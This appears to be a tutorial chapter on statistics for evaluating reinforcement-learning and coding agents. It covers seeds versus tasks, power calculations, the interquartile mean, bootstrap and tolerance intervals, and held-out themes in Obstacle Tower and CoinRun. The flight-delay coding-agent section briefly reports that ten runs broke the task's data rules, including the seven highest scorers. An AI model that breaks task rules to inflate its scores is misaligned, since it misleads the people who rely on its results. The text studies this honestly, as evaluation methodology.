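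Near-perfect agreement between runs can make a result look more reliable than it is. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent operated a computer to attempt 50 tasks under each of five seeds. It got full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks and in none of the runs on six others. The mean score hardly changed between runs, but that is weak evidence of how the agent would do on 50 other tasks.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that one agent's results on 87 tasks had a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. By these figures, running all 87 tasks five times would give a standard error of 0.042 when estimating performance on tasks in general. Running 435 different tasks once each, which takes the same number of runs, would give 0.021.

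Repeated runs still matter when the tasks are fixed, as in a shared public benchmark. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. They conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be due to chance. Scores would vary more if the tasks also changed. One agent averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs on the same tasks, but a single run on 500 newly drawn tasks would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

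Runs can vary more than tasks. *EVA-Bench* (2026) tests voice assistants in 213 simulated conversations with five trials of each, and the variance between trials exceeded the variance between conversations on all nine measures. Conversation is unpredictable, so the same scenario can go well once and badly the next time. When runs vary this much, repeating trials on a limited set of scenarios greatly reduces the error. Before choosing a design, a researcher can find out whether tasks or runs vary more by running a small pilot with two or more attempts at each level and estimating both standard deviations.

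Adding tasks also runs into a floor, like the 0.45 floors that five trained agents leave in the tower example. Hardy and colleagues analysed about 31,000 runs from 22 agent benchmarks to find out how reliably they rank the underlying language models. Each model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and some models suit some scaffolds better than others. Their measure of reliability, for $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, has the same structure as the variance formula for games:

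$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_{IMA}^2}{n_i n_a}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, which the benchmark is meant to detect. The other terms are error from models suiting particular tasks, error from models suiting particular scaffolds, and residual error. A value of 1 means that the ranking would be the same with other tasks and scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, the terms containing $n_i$ approach zero, but $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$ remains.

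Hardy and colleagues estimate that, with the few scaffolds in their data, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.097. For rankings meant to hold across many kinds of task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Similarly, testing on more games helps a researcher rank game-playing algorithms in general, whereas extra levels from one generator only make the result for that game more precise.

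## How many agents must be trained, and how should their scores be summarised?

Once an experiment has enough test levels, most of the remaining error comes from random differences between training runs. Reducing that error requires a full training run for each additional agent, so many influential papers have compared algorithms using five or fewer agents per algorithm. Whether five is enough depends on how much the scores of agents trained with the same algorithm vary and how small a difference between algorithms the researcher wants to detect.

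### Ten runs of the same algorithm

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents on the HalfCheetah running task with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO. The runs differed only in agent seed. Henderson and colleagues split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' learning curves with a t-test, which weighs the difference between two averages against the spread of the scores behind them. The result was p = 0.0016. If the two groups had been labelled as different algorithms, readers would probably have concluded that one was better.

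The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and Henderson and colleagues do not say how they chose theirs. With a random split, a valid test would give a p-value that low about once in 600 attempts. They also averaged tests along the whole training curve, which is not a standard procedure.

Scores varied with the implementation as well as the seed. Three published implementations of TRPO, with the same network, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. In another comparison, with five runs each, one algorithm scored 44% higher than another on a walking robot, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%.

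Henderson and colleagues make these recommendations:

- Report all hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses, such as network size), implementation details, experimental set-up and evaluation methods, for the baselines as well as the new method, and publish the code.
- Check that each baseline reaches its originally published score, and search for better settings if it doesn't.
- Run many trials with different agent seeds and average all of them, not just the best few.
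- Give confidence intervals and test whether differences are significant. The maximum return is not enough.
- Cover a range of environments, including those where the new method loses.
- Show what the agents do. In a swimming task, an agent can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" states that "there can be no specific number of trials specified as a recommendation" and suggests that researchers use a power analysis to estimate how many runs they need.

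### The power calculation

A power calculation gives the number of runs an experiment needs to detect a difference of a given size. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of scores between agents from the same algorithm, and $d$ the true difference between the averages of two algorithms. With $n$ agents per algorithm, the measured difference has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. The researcher also chooses two error rates: $\alpha$, the chance of declaring a difference between equally good algorithms, and $\beta$, the chance of missing a real one. Then

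$$n \approx 2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2,$$

where the $z$ values come from the bell curve. With the usual choices of 5% for $\alpha$ and 20% for $\beta$, they are 1.96 and 0.84. The true difference must be 1.96 standard errors to reach the significance threshold on average, and another 0.84 so that bad luck pulls the measured difference below the threshold only one time in five. The formula becomes $n \approx 15.7\,(s/d)^2$.

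| True difference between the algorithms | Agents needed per algorithm |
|---|---|
| two standard deviations | 4 |
| one standard deviation | 16 |
| half a standard deviation | 63 |
| a quarter of a standard deviation | 252 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of agents needed. The formula gives slightly too few agents when $n$ is small, because it assumes that the researcher knows $s$. An exact calculation for the t-test gives 6 agents in the first row instead of 4, and 17 and 64 in the next two.

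The number of agents needed can be uncertain when it is estimated from only a few runs. In the hovering task from *GzDRL*, five agents' returns averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27. At that standard deviation, detecting a 5% improvement, about 0.9 points, would take about 31 agents per algorithm. But the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.8 to 3.6, so the number needed could be from about 11 to more than 250.

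### Corrections for small samples

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, studied how far the usual tests can be trusted with so few runs. They ran the same code for Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a robot-control algorithm, in two groups of five seeds on HalfCheetah and found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.031).

They then measured how often this happens by repeatedly drawing two groups at random from 42 runs of one algorithm, testing for a difference and counting the false positives. A sound test at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of comparisons. With five runs per group, the rate was about 10% for bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the scores, and only slightly above 5% for Welch's t-test, which allows the two algorithms' scores to have different spreads.

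The t-test does better than the bootstrap because its threshold rises as the sample shrinks. Its 95% interval for an average extends 4.3 standard errors on either side with three runs, 2.8 with five and 2.3 with ten. The bootstrap only resamples the observed scores and makes no such adjustment, so a few similar scores produce a narrow interval.

A small pilot study also tends to make the main experiment too small. With five runs, the estimated standard deviation is on average about 6% too low, and it is often much further off. Colas and colleagues give an example in which each algorithm needs 17 runs, but a pilot that underestimated the standard deviation by 40% would lead to only 7.

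Their worked example compares two versions of DDPG. After five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, and the difference was not significant. They calculated that a test with five runs would miss a real difference of that size 51% of the time, and that ten runs would cut this to 19%. With ten runs, the difference was significant. Their calculation assumes a one-sided test, which is appropriate if the researcher decided in advance which version should win. For the more common two-sided test, the same method gives about a 30% chance of missing the difference with ten runs.

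Colas and colleagues recommend using Welch's test rather than the bootstrap, setting a significance threshold below 5%, and correcting for multiple comparisons. They also recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot study and more runs in the main experiment than the calculated number. Most papers use fewer than 20 runs in their entire experiment. Where training is expensive, a researcher could estimate $s$ from other people's runs instead, but only if those people published the individual scores.

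### Sixteen games, sixteen chances to be wrong

Comparing a method with PPO separately on each of Procgen's 16 games takes 16 tests. If the method has no effect and each test has a 5% false positive rate, the chance that at least one game shows a "significant" difference is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 16 games, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.003. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation then takes 29 agents per game instead of 16. Patterson and colleagues recommend making fewer comparisons instead, for example by testing a change only against the algorithm it modifies, since not every paper on a new algorithm needs a leaderboard.

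Another way to avoid 16 tests is to combine the games into one score and test that. The games must then share a scale. In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues use

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R$ is the agent's mean return on a game, $R_{\min}$ is the return of an agent trained without seeing the screen, and $R_{\max}$ is roughly the best achievable return. For CoinRun these constants are 5 and 10. An agent that finishes 80% of levels has a mean return of 8 and a normalised score of 0.6, while one that finishes half of them scores zero. Since the constants differ between the easy and hard versions for many games, a paper should state which set it used.

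Many papers instead divide each method's return by PPO's. Suppose PPO earns 2 on one game and 8 on another, and a new method earns 6 and 8. The ratios are 3 and 1, and their average of 2 suggests that the method doubles PPO's performance, although it only matched PPO on the second game. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that these ratios often have a long upper tail on Procgen, so a few games determine the average. They recommend min-max normalisation.

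### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues also propose changing how researchers combine the normalised scores. A few extreme scores can change the mean a lot. Atari papers traditionally used the median of the game averages, which depends only on the middle one or two games and varies a lot between repeated experiments.

To compute their alternative, the interquartile mean, the researcher pools the scores from all games and agents, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Here are invented normalised scores for four games, with two agents trained on each.

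| Game | One agent | Another agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The lowest two scores are 0.05 and 0.10, and the highest two are 0.85 and 0.95. The remaining four average (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.42 + 0.48) / 4 = 0.40. The ordinary mean of all eight is 0.44.

In this example the interquartile mean excludes games A and D. If both agents' scores on game A fell to zero, it would still be 0.40. This makes it stable, but a method could lose all its skill on the hardest games without changing it. A table of results per game would show such a loss, so a paper should include one even if nobody tests each row for significance.

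### Intervals from a stratified bootstrap

A single average, however robust, doesn't show how much it would change if someone trained new agents. To estimate this, Agarwal and colleagues resample the scores separately within each game, which is why they call the bootstrap stratified. With $M$ games and $N$ agents per game, the procedure is:

1. For each game, draw $N$ scores at random from that game's $N$ scores, allowing repeats.
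2. Compute the interquartile mean of the new table of $M \times N$ scores.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times.
4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results as the 95% interval.

Every resampled table contains the same games in the same proportions, so the interval covers luck in training but not the choice of games.

Pooling scores across games helps because ten agents on each of 16 games give 160 scores, whereas Colas and colleagues had only a handful from one environment. Agarwal and colleagues checked the method on 26 Atari games for which they had trained many more agents. They found that intervals for the interquartile mean were reasonably accurate with ten agents per game.

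However, adding games cannot fully make up for having few agents. For an ordinary mean with $N$ agents per game, the resampled spread is on average $\sqrt{(N-1)/N}$ times what it should be, regardless of the number of games. The intervals are therefore about 5% too narrow with ten agents per game, 11% with five and 18% with three.

### Performance profiles and the probability of improvement

A performance profile shows all the scores at once. For each threshold $\tau$, it gives the fraction of runs that scored above it:

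$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[x_{m,n} > \tau\right],$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of agent $n$ on game $m$, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the invented example, half of the runs score above 0.4 and a quarter above 0.8. If one algorithm's curve lies above another's at every threshold, it is ahead on the mean, the median and the interquartile mean of the pooled runs. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the summary, and the researcher should say so.

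The probability of improvement answers a more direct question: if someone trains one agent with algorithm $X$ and one with algorithm $Y$ on the same game, how likely is $X$'s agent to score higher? For each game, the researcher compares every agent of $X$ with every agent of $Y$:

$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} S(x_{m,i},\, y_{m,j}),$$

where $N$ and $K$ are the numbers of agents, and $S$ is 1 if $X$'s agent scored higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose that on one game $X$'s agents scored 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and $Y$'s scored 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70. Of the nine pairings, $X$ wins six, so the probability is 0.67. A value of 0.5 means that neither algorithm tends to win. The measure ignores the size of the win, so an algorithm that is always 1% better gets the same score as one that is always twice as good.

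Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to published Procgen results with ten agents on each of the 16 games. For pairs of methods where one paper had claimed to improve on another's method, they estimated how likely the newer method was to score higher. For several of these pairs, the probability was only 50% to 70%. UCB-DrAC, which learns which image distortions to train with, had only a 40% to 50% chance of outscoring Prioritized Level Replay, which chooses which training levels to repeat.

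If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both algorithms, a 70% chance of winning corresponds to a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. By the power calculation, detecting that difference on a single game takes about 29 agents per algorithm. A 60% chance corresponds to about 0.36 standard deviations and takes about 120 agents per algorithm. Pooling 16 games makes such differences easier to detect, but a paper with three or five agents per game has little basis for claiming that its method wins on any particular game.

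### Are a hundred runs necessary?

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how often 95% bootstrap intervals miss the true value. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small classic problems, about 334,000 times for each pairing of algorithm and problem, so they knew the true averages almost exactly. From these runs they drew 1,000 simulated experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per pairing.

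Confidence intervals from small experiments missed the true value too often. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and environment, although the caption of their graph puts the threshold at 10, 50 or 100 runs, depending on how they weighted the environments. The weighting scheme that worked with 10 runs did so only because its intervals were too wide to tell the algorithms apart. Even with 100 runs, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, and finding the best of several similar algorithms could take hundreds or thousands of runs.

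This finding contradicts the result of Agarwal and colleagues less directly than it seems to, partly because the two results concern different measures. Jordan and colleagues measured intervals for the mean, which includes rare failures that the interquartile mean discards. They chose the mean because someone who needs an algorithm to work reliably on every problem cares about its worst results. They also required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, which is harder than getting one interval right at a time. Ten agents per game can give a fair interval for typical performance across a large suite of games, but that interval is weak evidence about how often training fails.

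The usual objection to 100 runs is the compute they require, and Jordan and colleagues raise it themselves. They estimate that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much compute as current practice, which they consider impractical when one run takes hours. On Procgen, comparing two algorithms with 100 agents on each of 16 games takes 3,200 training runs. At 2019 speeds, that is about 400 days on one processor for the easy version and almost nine years for the hard one.

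They conclude that researchers should claim less from benchmarks and add experiments about how an algorithm works. Of 144 empirical reinforcement-learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, 91% contained benchmark comparisons and 35% contained experiments about how an algorithm works. Their example of such an experiment compares exploration methods in a small grid of four rooms. They measured how close each agent's estimates of future reward came to the best possible ones across the whole grid, including places the agent rarely visits. Restarting agents in rarely visited places improved the estimates across the whole grid, which could not have been seen from final scores alone. The grid is small enough to run 100 agents per method with little compute, but the finding may not hold for large networks and games.

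### Confidence intervals, tolerance intervals and agents that fail

A confidence interval shows how precisely the researcher knows the average, and it shrinks towards zero width as the number of runs grows. Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval for showing how much agents vary. It gives a range that contains a chosen proportion of agents at a chosen confidence level, such as 90% of all agents the algorithm could produce, with 95% confidence. As the number of runs grows, it approaches the true range.

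An average return can be a poor guide for anyone who will train one agent and use it. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The average return was about −425, but the most common outcome was about −450, and some agents scored around −250. Hardly any agents would score within a narrow confidence interval around −425.

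Tolerance intervals need more runs than most papers have. Without assumptions about the shape of the score distribution, a researcher needs 46 runs to be 95% confident that the range from the worst score to the best contains at least 90% of all agents' scores. With five runs, that confidence is only about 8%.

Small experiments can easily miss rare failures. On PuddleWorld, a navigation task with penalty areas, about 5% of DQN agents did very badly. Ten runs have about a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of including none of these agents. In the ten-run sample that Patterson and colleagues show, every agent did well, so the estimated average was too high and the estimated spread too small. Four of the intervals they tried missed the true average. One very cautious type of interval included it, but needed as many as 1,000 runs to separate DQN from a competing algorithm, whereas the ordinary bootstrap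 needed 30.

They found that about 30 runs were enough to estimate the average in this example. But 30 runs have a 21% chance of including no failed agent, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

The interquartile mean can discard the scores of agents that failed. If eight of ten agents score 0.8 and two score zero, the mean is 0.64 but the interquartile mean is 0.8. Patterson and colleagues saw DQN agents that flew off into space in a moon-landing game, and others that learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. Discarding such agents would hide a real property of the algorithm. Patterson and colleagues consider the interquartile mean most useful across a collection of games, where it stops a trivial or almost impossible game from dominating the result. For a single game, a paper should show every agent's score.

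### Interval widths measured in 2026

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured how intervals narrow as more seeds are added. CRAX is a set of simulated robot tasks in which agents must earn reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. It runs on graphics processors, and one PPO run of 500 million steps took about 13 minutes, so they could train 20 agents for each of eight algorithms on each of eight tasks.

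The percentages are half the width of the 95% interval divided by the mean, so 22% means that a mean of 100 is known to within 22 either way. The last column gives the half-width that the t-test formula predicts, in standard deviations between agents.

| Seeds | Measured half-width, as a share of the mean | Predicted half-width, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% | 9.0 |
| 3 | 40% | 2.5 |
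| 5 | 22% | 1.2 |
| 10 | about 5% to 30%, depending on the task | 0.7 |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, though they used ten for their main results. The intervals do shrink slowly after the fifth seed, but an interval of 22% is still wide. By the same formula, the interval for the difference between two such algorithms would be about 26% either way, so a true difference of 20% would usually go undetected. These percentages average over reward and safety cost, and a few tasks with very low costs could inflate them, so they are a rough guide for other benchmarks.

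A narrow interval from only a few seeds can be misleading. On two of the eight tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree. A researcher who stopped at three seeds would have had no sign that the interval was too narrow.

Fast simulators also weaken the objection that training many agents takes too much computing time. At 13 minutes per run, 100 agents take about 22 hours on one processor. A researcher could meet Jordan and colleagues' standard in such simulators, at least when comparing two algorithms on a few tasks.

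### What to do on a small budget

When the number of training runs is fixed, the most important decision is which algorithms to compare. Training ten agents for each of two algorithms gives a better answer than training five for each of four, and it requires no correction for multiple comparisons. If only a few agents can be trained, it is usually best to compare the new method with only the algorithm it modifies.

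A paper's claims should match the differences its design can detect. With a two-sided t-test on one game, three agents per algorithm give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three standard deviations. With five agents, the difference must be about two standard deviations for the same chance of detection, and with ten, about 1.3. A non-significant result from five agents per algorithm is therefore very weak evidence that the two methods are equally good. The paper should also report the interval for the difference, which shows how large an advantage is still consistent with the data.

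A claim about a suite of games needs fewer agents per game than a claim about a single game. Five agents on each of 16 games make 80 runs per algorithm. If the method improves scores on every game by a similar number of standard deviations, the power formula gives a detectable average improvement of about 0.44 standard deviations. Detecting that improvement on a single game would also take about 80 agents per algorithm, so the suite provides evidence about more games for the same number of runs. However, five agents per game are too few to support a firm claim about any one game.

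Pairing runs can make each one more informative. Patterson and colleagues advise analysing the differences between matched runs, such as those of two agents trained on the same levels. This only works if the environment has its own random-number generator, separate from the agent's. If one global seed controls both, networks of different sizes need different numbers of random values for their initial weights, so the agents start in different places even though their seeds match. Pairing doesn't help when matched runs are no more alike than unmatched ones.

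Researchers should fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them, whatever the result. They should also train fresh agents for the final comparison after choosing the hyperparameters. Otherwise the reported score partly reflects the luck that got those settings chosen, and Patterson and colleagues point out that this luck grows with the number of settings tried.

A table of every agent's score on every game takes up little space in a report and lets readers compute any summary they prefer. The main text can then give the interquartile mean with its stratified bootstrap interval, the ordinary mean beside it to show the effect of failures, and the number of agents per game. Shaded bands in graphs need a label, because readers can easily mistake a band of one standard error, which many papers use, for a 95% interval. With ten runs, a one-standard-error band contains the true average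 only about two times in three.

### The same calculation for coding agents

Coding agents have a similar problem, but the randomness comes from running a finished model repeatedly, not from training. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs. Detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about nine runs of the benchmark, and a gain of 1 point takes about 36. The formula above gives the same numbers of runs per agent if the standard deviation is 1.5 points, close to what Bjarnason and colleagues measured. Comparing two agents with nine runs each takes 9,000 attempted repairs.

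Comparing agents on a single task can require many more runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of an agent program and a language model 52 times each, and scored every result on a million flights that the agents never saw. The typical standard deviation between repeated runs of the same pairing was 0.0107 on the accuracy scale they used, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart. When they compared pairings using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They would need 39 to 113 runs of each pairing to detect the differences reliably.

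Three attempts were still useful for selecting a program. Rejecting any that broke the task's data rules, then choosing the best of the rest on a separate set of flights, improved the median result by 0.0081 over a single attempt. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Removing these ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the differences between the pairings' averages.

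## How should a held-out visual theme be tested?

Testing more agents and levels makes a score more precise only for environments that look like the ones in the test. Measuring how well an agent handles a new look requires held-out themes, which are much scarcer than levels. Obstacle Tower, for example, has only five. A theme can also make the game harder or easier, so a low score on a new theme may not be due only to its unfamiliar look.

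### Three known themes and two unseen ones

Pleines and colleagues ran a more controlled theme test than the 2019 paper did. They trained three PPO agents on 100 towers, with the Ancient, Industrial and Modern themes alternating at random, and kept the Moorish and Future themes for testing. They ended every tower after ten floors because the simulator was slow.

At regular intervals, each agent was tested on five new towers, playing every tower three times in each of the five themes. Because the towers were the same in every theme, differences between themes cannot be due to the choice of layouts.

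By the end of training, the agents averaged about floor 6 in new towers with known themes, against 8.66 in their training towers. In the two unseen themes they averaged 1.15 and 0.93, about five floors lower. New towers may hurt performance more than these scores suggest, because the ten-floor limit left agents little room to score higher on the training towers. The paper also doesn't report a random agent's score, so an average of one floor in an unseen theme could be luck.

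The paper is inconsistent about which themes were unseen. The experiment description and graph captions list Moorish and Future, but the results text lists Moorish and Industrial. The first version is almost certainly right, because the paper later reports how well the agents learned an Industrial puzzle in training. The score of 0.93 is therefore probably for Future.

The paper also reports the wrong number of test episodes. It gives 75 as the total for all three agents, but each agent played 75 (five towers, three times each, in five themes), so the total is 225. Each theme's average at a given checkpoint therefore covers 45 episodes, not 15. The correction makes little difference to the strength of the evidence, which depends mainly on the numbers of towers (five), agents (three) and unseen themes (two).

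Pleines and colleagues also disclose that their code mistakenly divided the pixel values by 255 twice, so the network received values between 0 and about 0.004 instead of between 0 and 1. The mistake affected every theme, so the comparison is still valid, but agents trained on properly scaled images might have performed better on the new themes.

### Separating new layouts from new looks

Testing an agent on a new tower in a new theme changes both the tower and the theme. Separating the effects of these two changes requires four scores, and the experiment provides three of them.

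| | Known themes | Unseen themes |
|---|---|---|
| Training towers | 8.66 | not reported |
| New towers | about 6 | 1.15 and 0.93 |

Papers usually don't report how an agent performs in its training towers when they are drawn in an unseen theme. Testing this takes some extra episodes but no extra training. It would show whether an agent loses its skill when only the look changes, even in a tower it has practised for millions of steps.

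Without the agents' score in the training towers with a new theme, we can't tell how the effects of a new theme and a new tower combine. If a new theme always lowers the score by about five floors, the agents should reach about floor 3.7 in the training towers. If it always lowers the score by about 83%, they should reach only about floor 1.5. A score near 8 would mean that the agents can handle a new theme in a familiar tower and fail only when both are new.

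Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested this case in CoinRun in *Network Randomization*. They trained PPO agents on a single level for 100 million steps, until the agents finished it every time, and then changed only the style of the background. The success rate fell to 34.6%, averaged over three training runs. The pits, enemies and coin had not moved, so the same button presses would still have worked. The agents must have relied on background details that were irrelevant to the task.

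Common remedies for overfitting helped little. Randomly changing the colours during training raised the success rate on unseen backgrounds to 43.1%, and masking parts of the picture raised it to 41.9%. Lee and colleagues' method reached 78.1%. It passes most training pictures through a layer of random weights and keeps replacing those weights, so the agent sees the same scene in many colours and textures.

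In a larger experiment they trained agents on 500 levels using half of CoinRun's themes, then tested them on 1,000 other levels that used the other half. PPO with masking finished 39.8% of these levels, and the new method finished 58.7%. The layouts and the look both changed, so the scores belong in the bottom right cell. They show which method did better, but not how much of the failure came from the new look.

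### A single held-out theme is a sample of one

The strong test in the original Obstacle Tower paper held out one theme, Industrial. Testing on a thousand Industrial towers would give a very precise score for Industrial but wouldn't show how scores vary between themes, just as repeated runs on one test level don't show how scores vary between levels.

Pleines and colleagues' two unseen themes are better evidence. If they are treated as a random sample, a 95% interval for the average over all possible themes extends up to about 2.4 floors, still far below the 6 that agents reached in known themes. The steep drop is therefore unlikely to be specific to these two themes, although scores this close to zero can't differ much between themes.

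Rotating the held-out theme uses all five. A researcher trains one group of agents without Ancient, another without Industrial, and so on, and tests every group on the same new towers in all five themes. Each theme then has an average score $K_t$ from agents that trained with it and an average score $U_t$ from agents that did not. The cost of an unseen theme is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5}\left(K_t - U_t\right).$$

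Comparing agents that have trained on a theme with agents that have not, both tested on that theme, accounts for some themes being harder than others. Suppose agents reach floor 4 in Ancient when they have trained on it, floor 1 when they have not, and floor 6.5 on average in the other themes. A researcher who held out only Ancient and compared it with the other themes would report a loss of 5.5 floors. Compared with agents trained on Ancient, the loss is 3 floors.

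Rotation needs at least five training runs, one for each held-out theme. Pleines and colleagues say they trained on only one split of the themes because the simulator is slow. On their machine, a ten-floor tower ran at 51 steps per second, while CoinRun ran at 5,375. But a researcher who can train five agents can still hold out a different theme from each, instead of training all five on the same split. The spread of the results then mixes randomness in training with differences between themes, though the average covers both. Holding out two themes per run, in a cycle, gives every theme two scores from agents that never trained on it. This still takes only five runs, but each agent trains on three themes instead of four.

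The number of training themes matters for the same reason as the number of training levels. In a 3D maze, Lee and colleagues' ordinary PPO agents scored 55.4 in unseen styles after training in one style, and 218.3 after training in 16. A report should therefore state how many themes the agents trained on and which were held out.

Even a full rotation covers only themes that one company's artists drew. The five results are also not independent, because the training sets overlap. Robot researchers can sample looks more widely because a texture is easier to replace than a whole theme. *RoboAug* (2026) tests one manipulation task on 170 unseen backgrounds, grouped into regular geometric patterns, structured designs such as flowers and animals, and irregular patterns. With that many backgrounds, researchers can estimate how much success varies across them.

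### When a theme changes more than the look

In the notation of the contextual Markov decision process, a clean theme test changes only $\phi$, the function that turns a state into a picture. But Juliani and colleagues designed Obstacle Tower's themes to vary the 3D models as well as the textures and colours, so a new theme can change the shape of an obstacle.

In the hardest key puzzle in Pleines and colleagues' experiment, the agent has to make two precise jumps in a row to reach the key. In 150 episodes per theme on new towers, the final agents solved it 33% of the time in Modern, 30% in Industrial and never in Ancient. All three were training themes, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the difference. Pleines and colleagues suspect that the key is hard to see in Ancient, where everything is brownish. Each theme also has its own version of the jump, and the Ancient version may be harder to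 perform.

The themes also differed on easier floors. In all three training runs, the agents improved first in Modern, then Industrial, then Ancient, and this order appeared before they met any key puzzles. Averaging the three known themes hides these differences, so a paper should report each theme's score separately.

In a standard tower, the theme changes as the difficulty rises. The Moorish theme and the block-pushing puzzles both first appear on floor 10, so a low score on Moorish floors may be due more to the puzzles than to the artwork. Pleines and colleagues avoided this by using all their training themes from the ground floor and stopping before the block puzzles. In version 1.3, which Booth used, the seed determined both the layout and the theme of each floor, so a new seed could change both at once.

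Researchers can train some agents directly on a held-out theme to check whether it is simply harder. Lee and colleagues did this for their larger CoinRun experiment, training agents on the same layouts in the unseen themes to estimate the best achievable score. Rotating which theme is held out provides the same control without additional runs.

### Interpolation, combination and extrapolation

Kirk and colleagues classify tests by how the test settings relate to the training settings. Their example is a simulator with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. The last column of the table applies the same classes to Obstacle Tower.

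| Class of test | Friction and gravity | A comparable test in Obstacle Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation: settings from the training range | friction 0.5, gravity 1 | a new tower in a known theme |
| Combinatorial interpolation: known values in a new combination | friction 0.5, gravity 0.5 | Moorish on floor 2, after training with Moorish only above floor 10 |
| Extrapolation along one factor | friction 0.2, gravity 0.5 | an unseen theme on the usual floors |
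| Extrapolation along several factors | friction 1.1, gravity 1.5 | an unseen theme on floors higher than any in training |

Combination tests are easy to overlook because each element is familiar on its own. *BridgeVLA++* (2026) includes one in which a real robot trains on a set of objects and skills, then has to carry out 13 object-skill pairings that no demonstration showed. A separate test of extrapolation uses seven objects from categories that are new to the robot.

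Kirk and colleagues expect extrapolation to be hardest for factors without a natural order. Friction values can be ordered, so 1.1 is close to 1, but visual themes such as Ancient and Modern have no such order. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement-learning agent to succeed with entirely new values of such factors, and think success will require prior knowledge, built-in assumptions or adaptation during the test. The poor scores in the Moorish and Future themes fit this expectation.

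The classification also explains their objection to benchmarks that let researchers control only the seed. In an earlier version of the same survey, *A Survey of Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers using such benchmarks can choose only whether to train on one level, a limited set or nearly all of them. The test levels always come from the same distribution. To measure the effect of a single factor, someone has to label the levels afterwards or take the generator apart.

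A low score on a seed-only benchmark shows that an agent generalizes badly, but not what to fix. Kirk and colleagues still want generators for the variety they provide, and cite Obstacle Tower as a good compromise because the seed determines the layout and the researcher can set the visual theme. A benchmark in which the researcher controls everything tests only the changes that somebody thought of.

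### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. This was many more than the 16,000 levels at which the generalization gap had almost closed in the original CoinRun study. They then put the coin at a random reachable place in each test level. The agents still dodged enemies and pits, but they usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

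Neither ordinary held-out levels nor a new theme would have revealed this, because the coin would still have been in its usual place, and an agent that heads for the coin would have scored the same as one that just runs right.

Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agents had learned to run to the end wall. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right.

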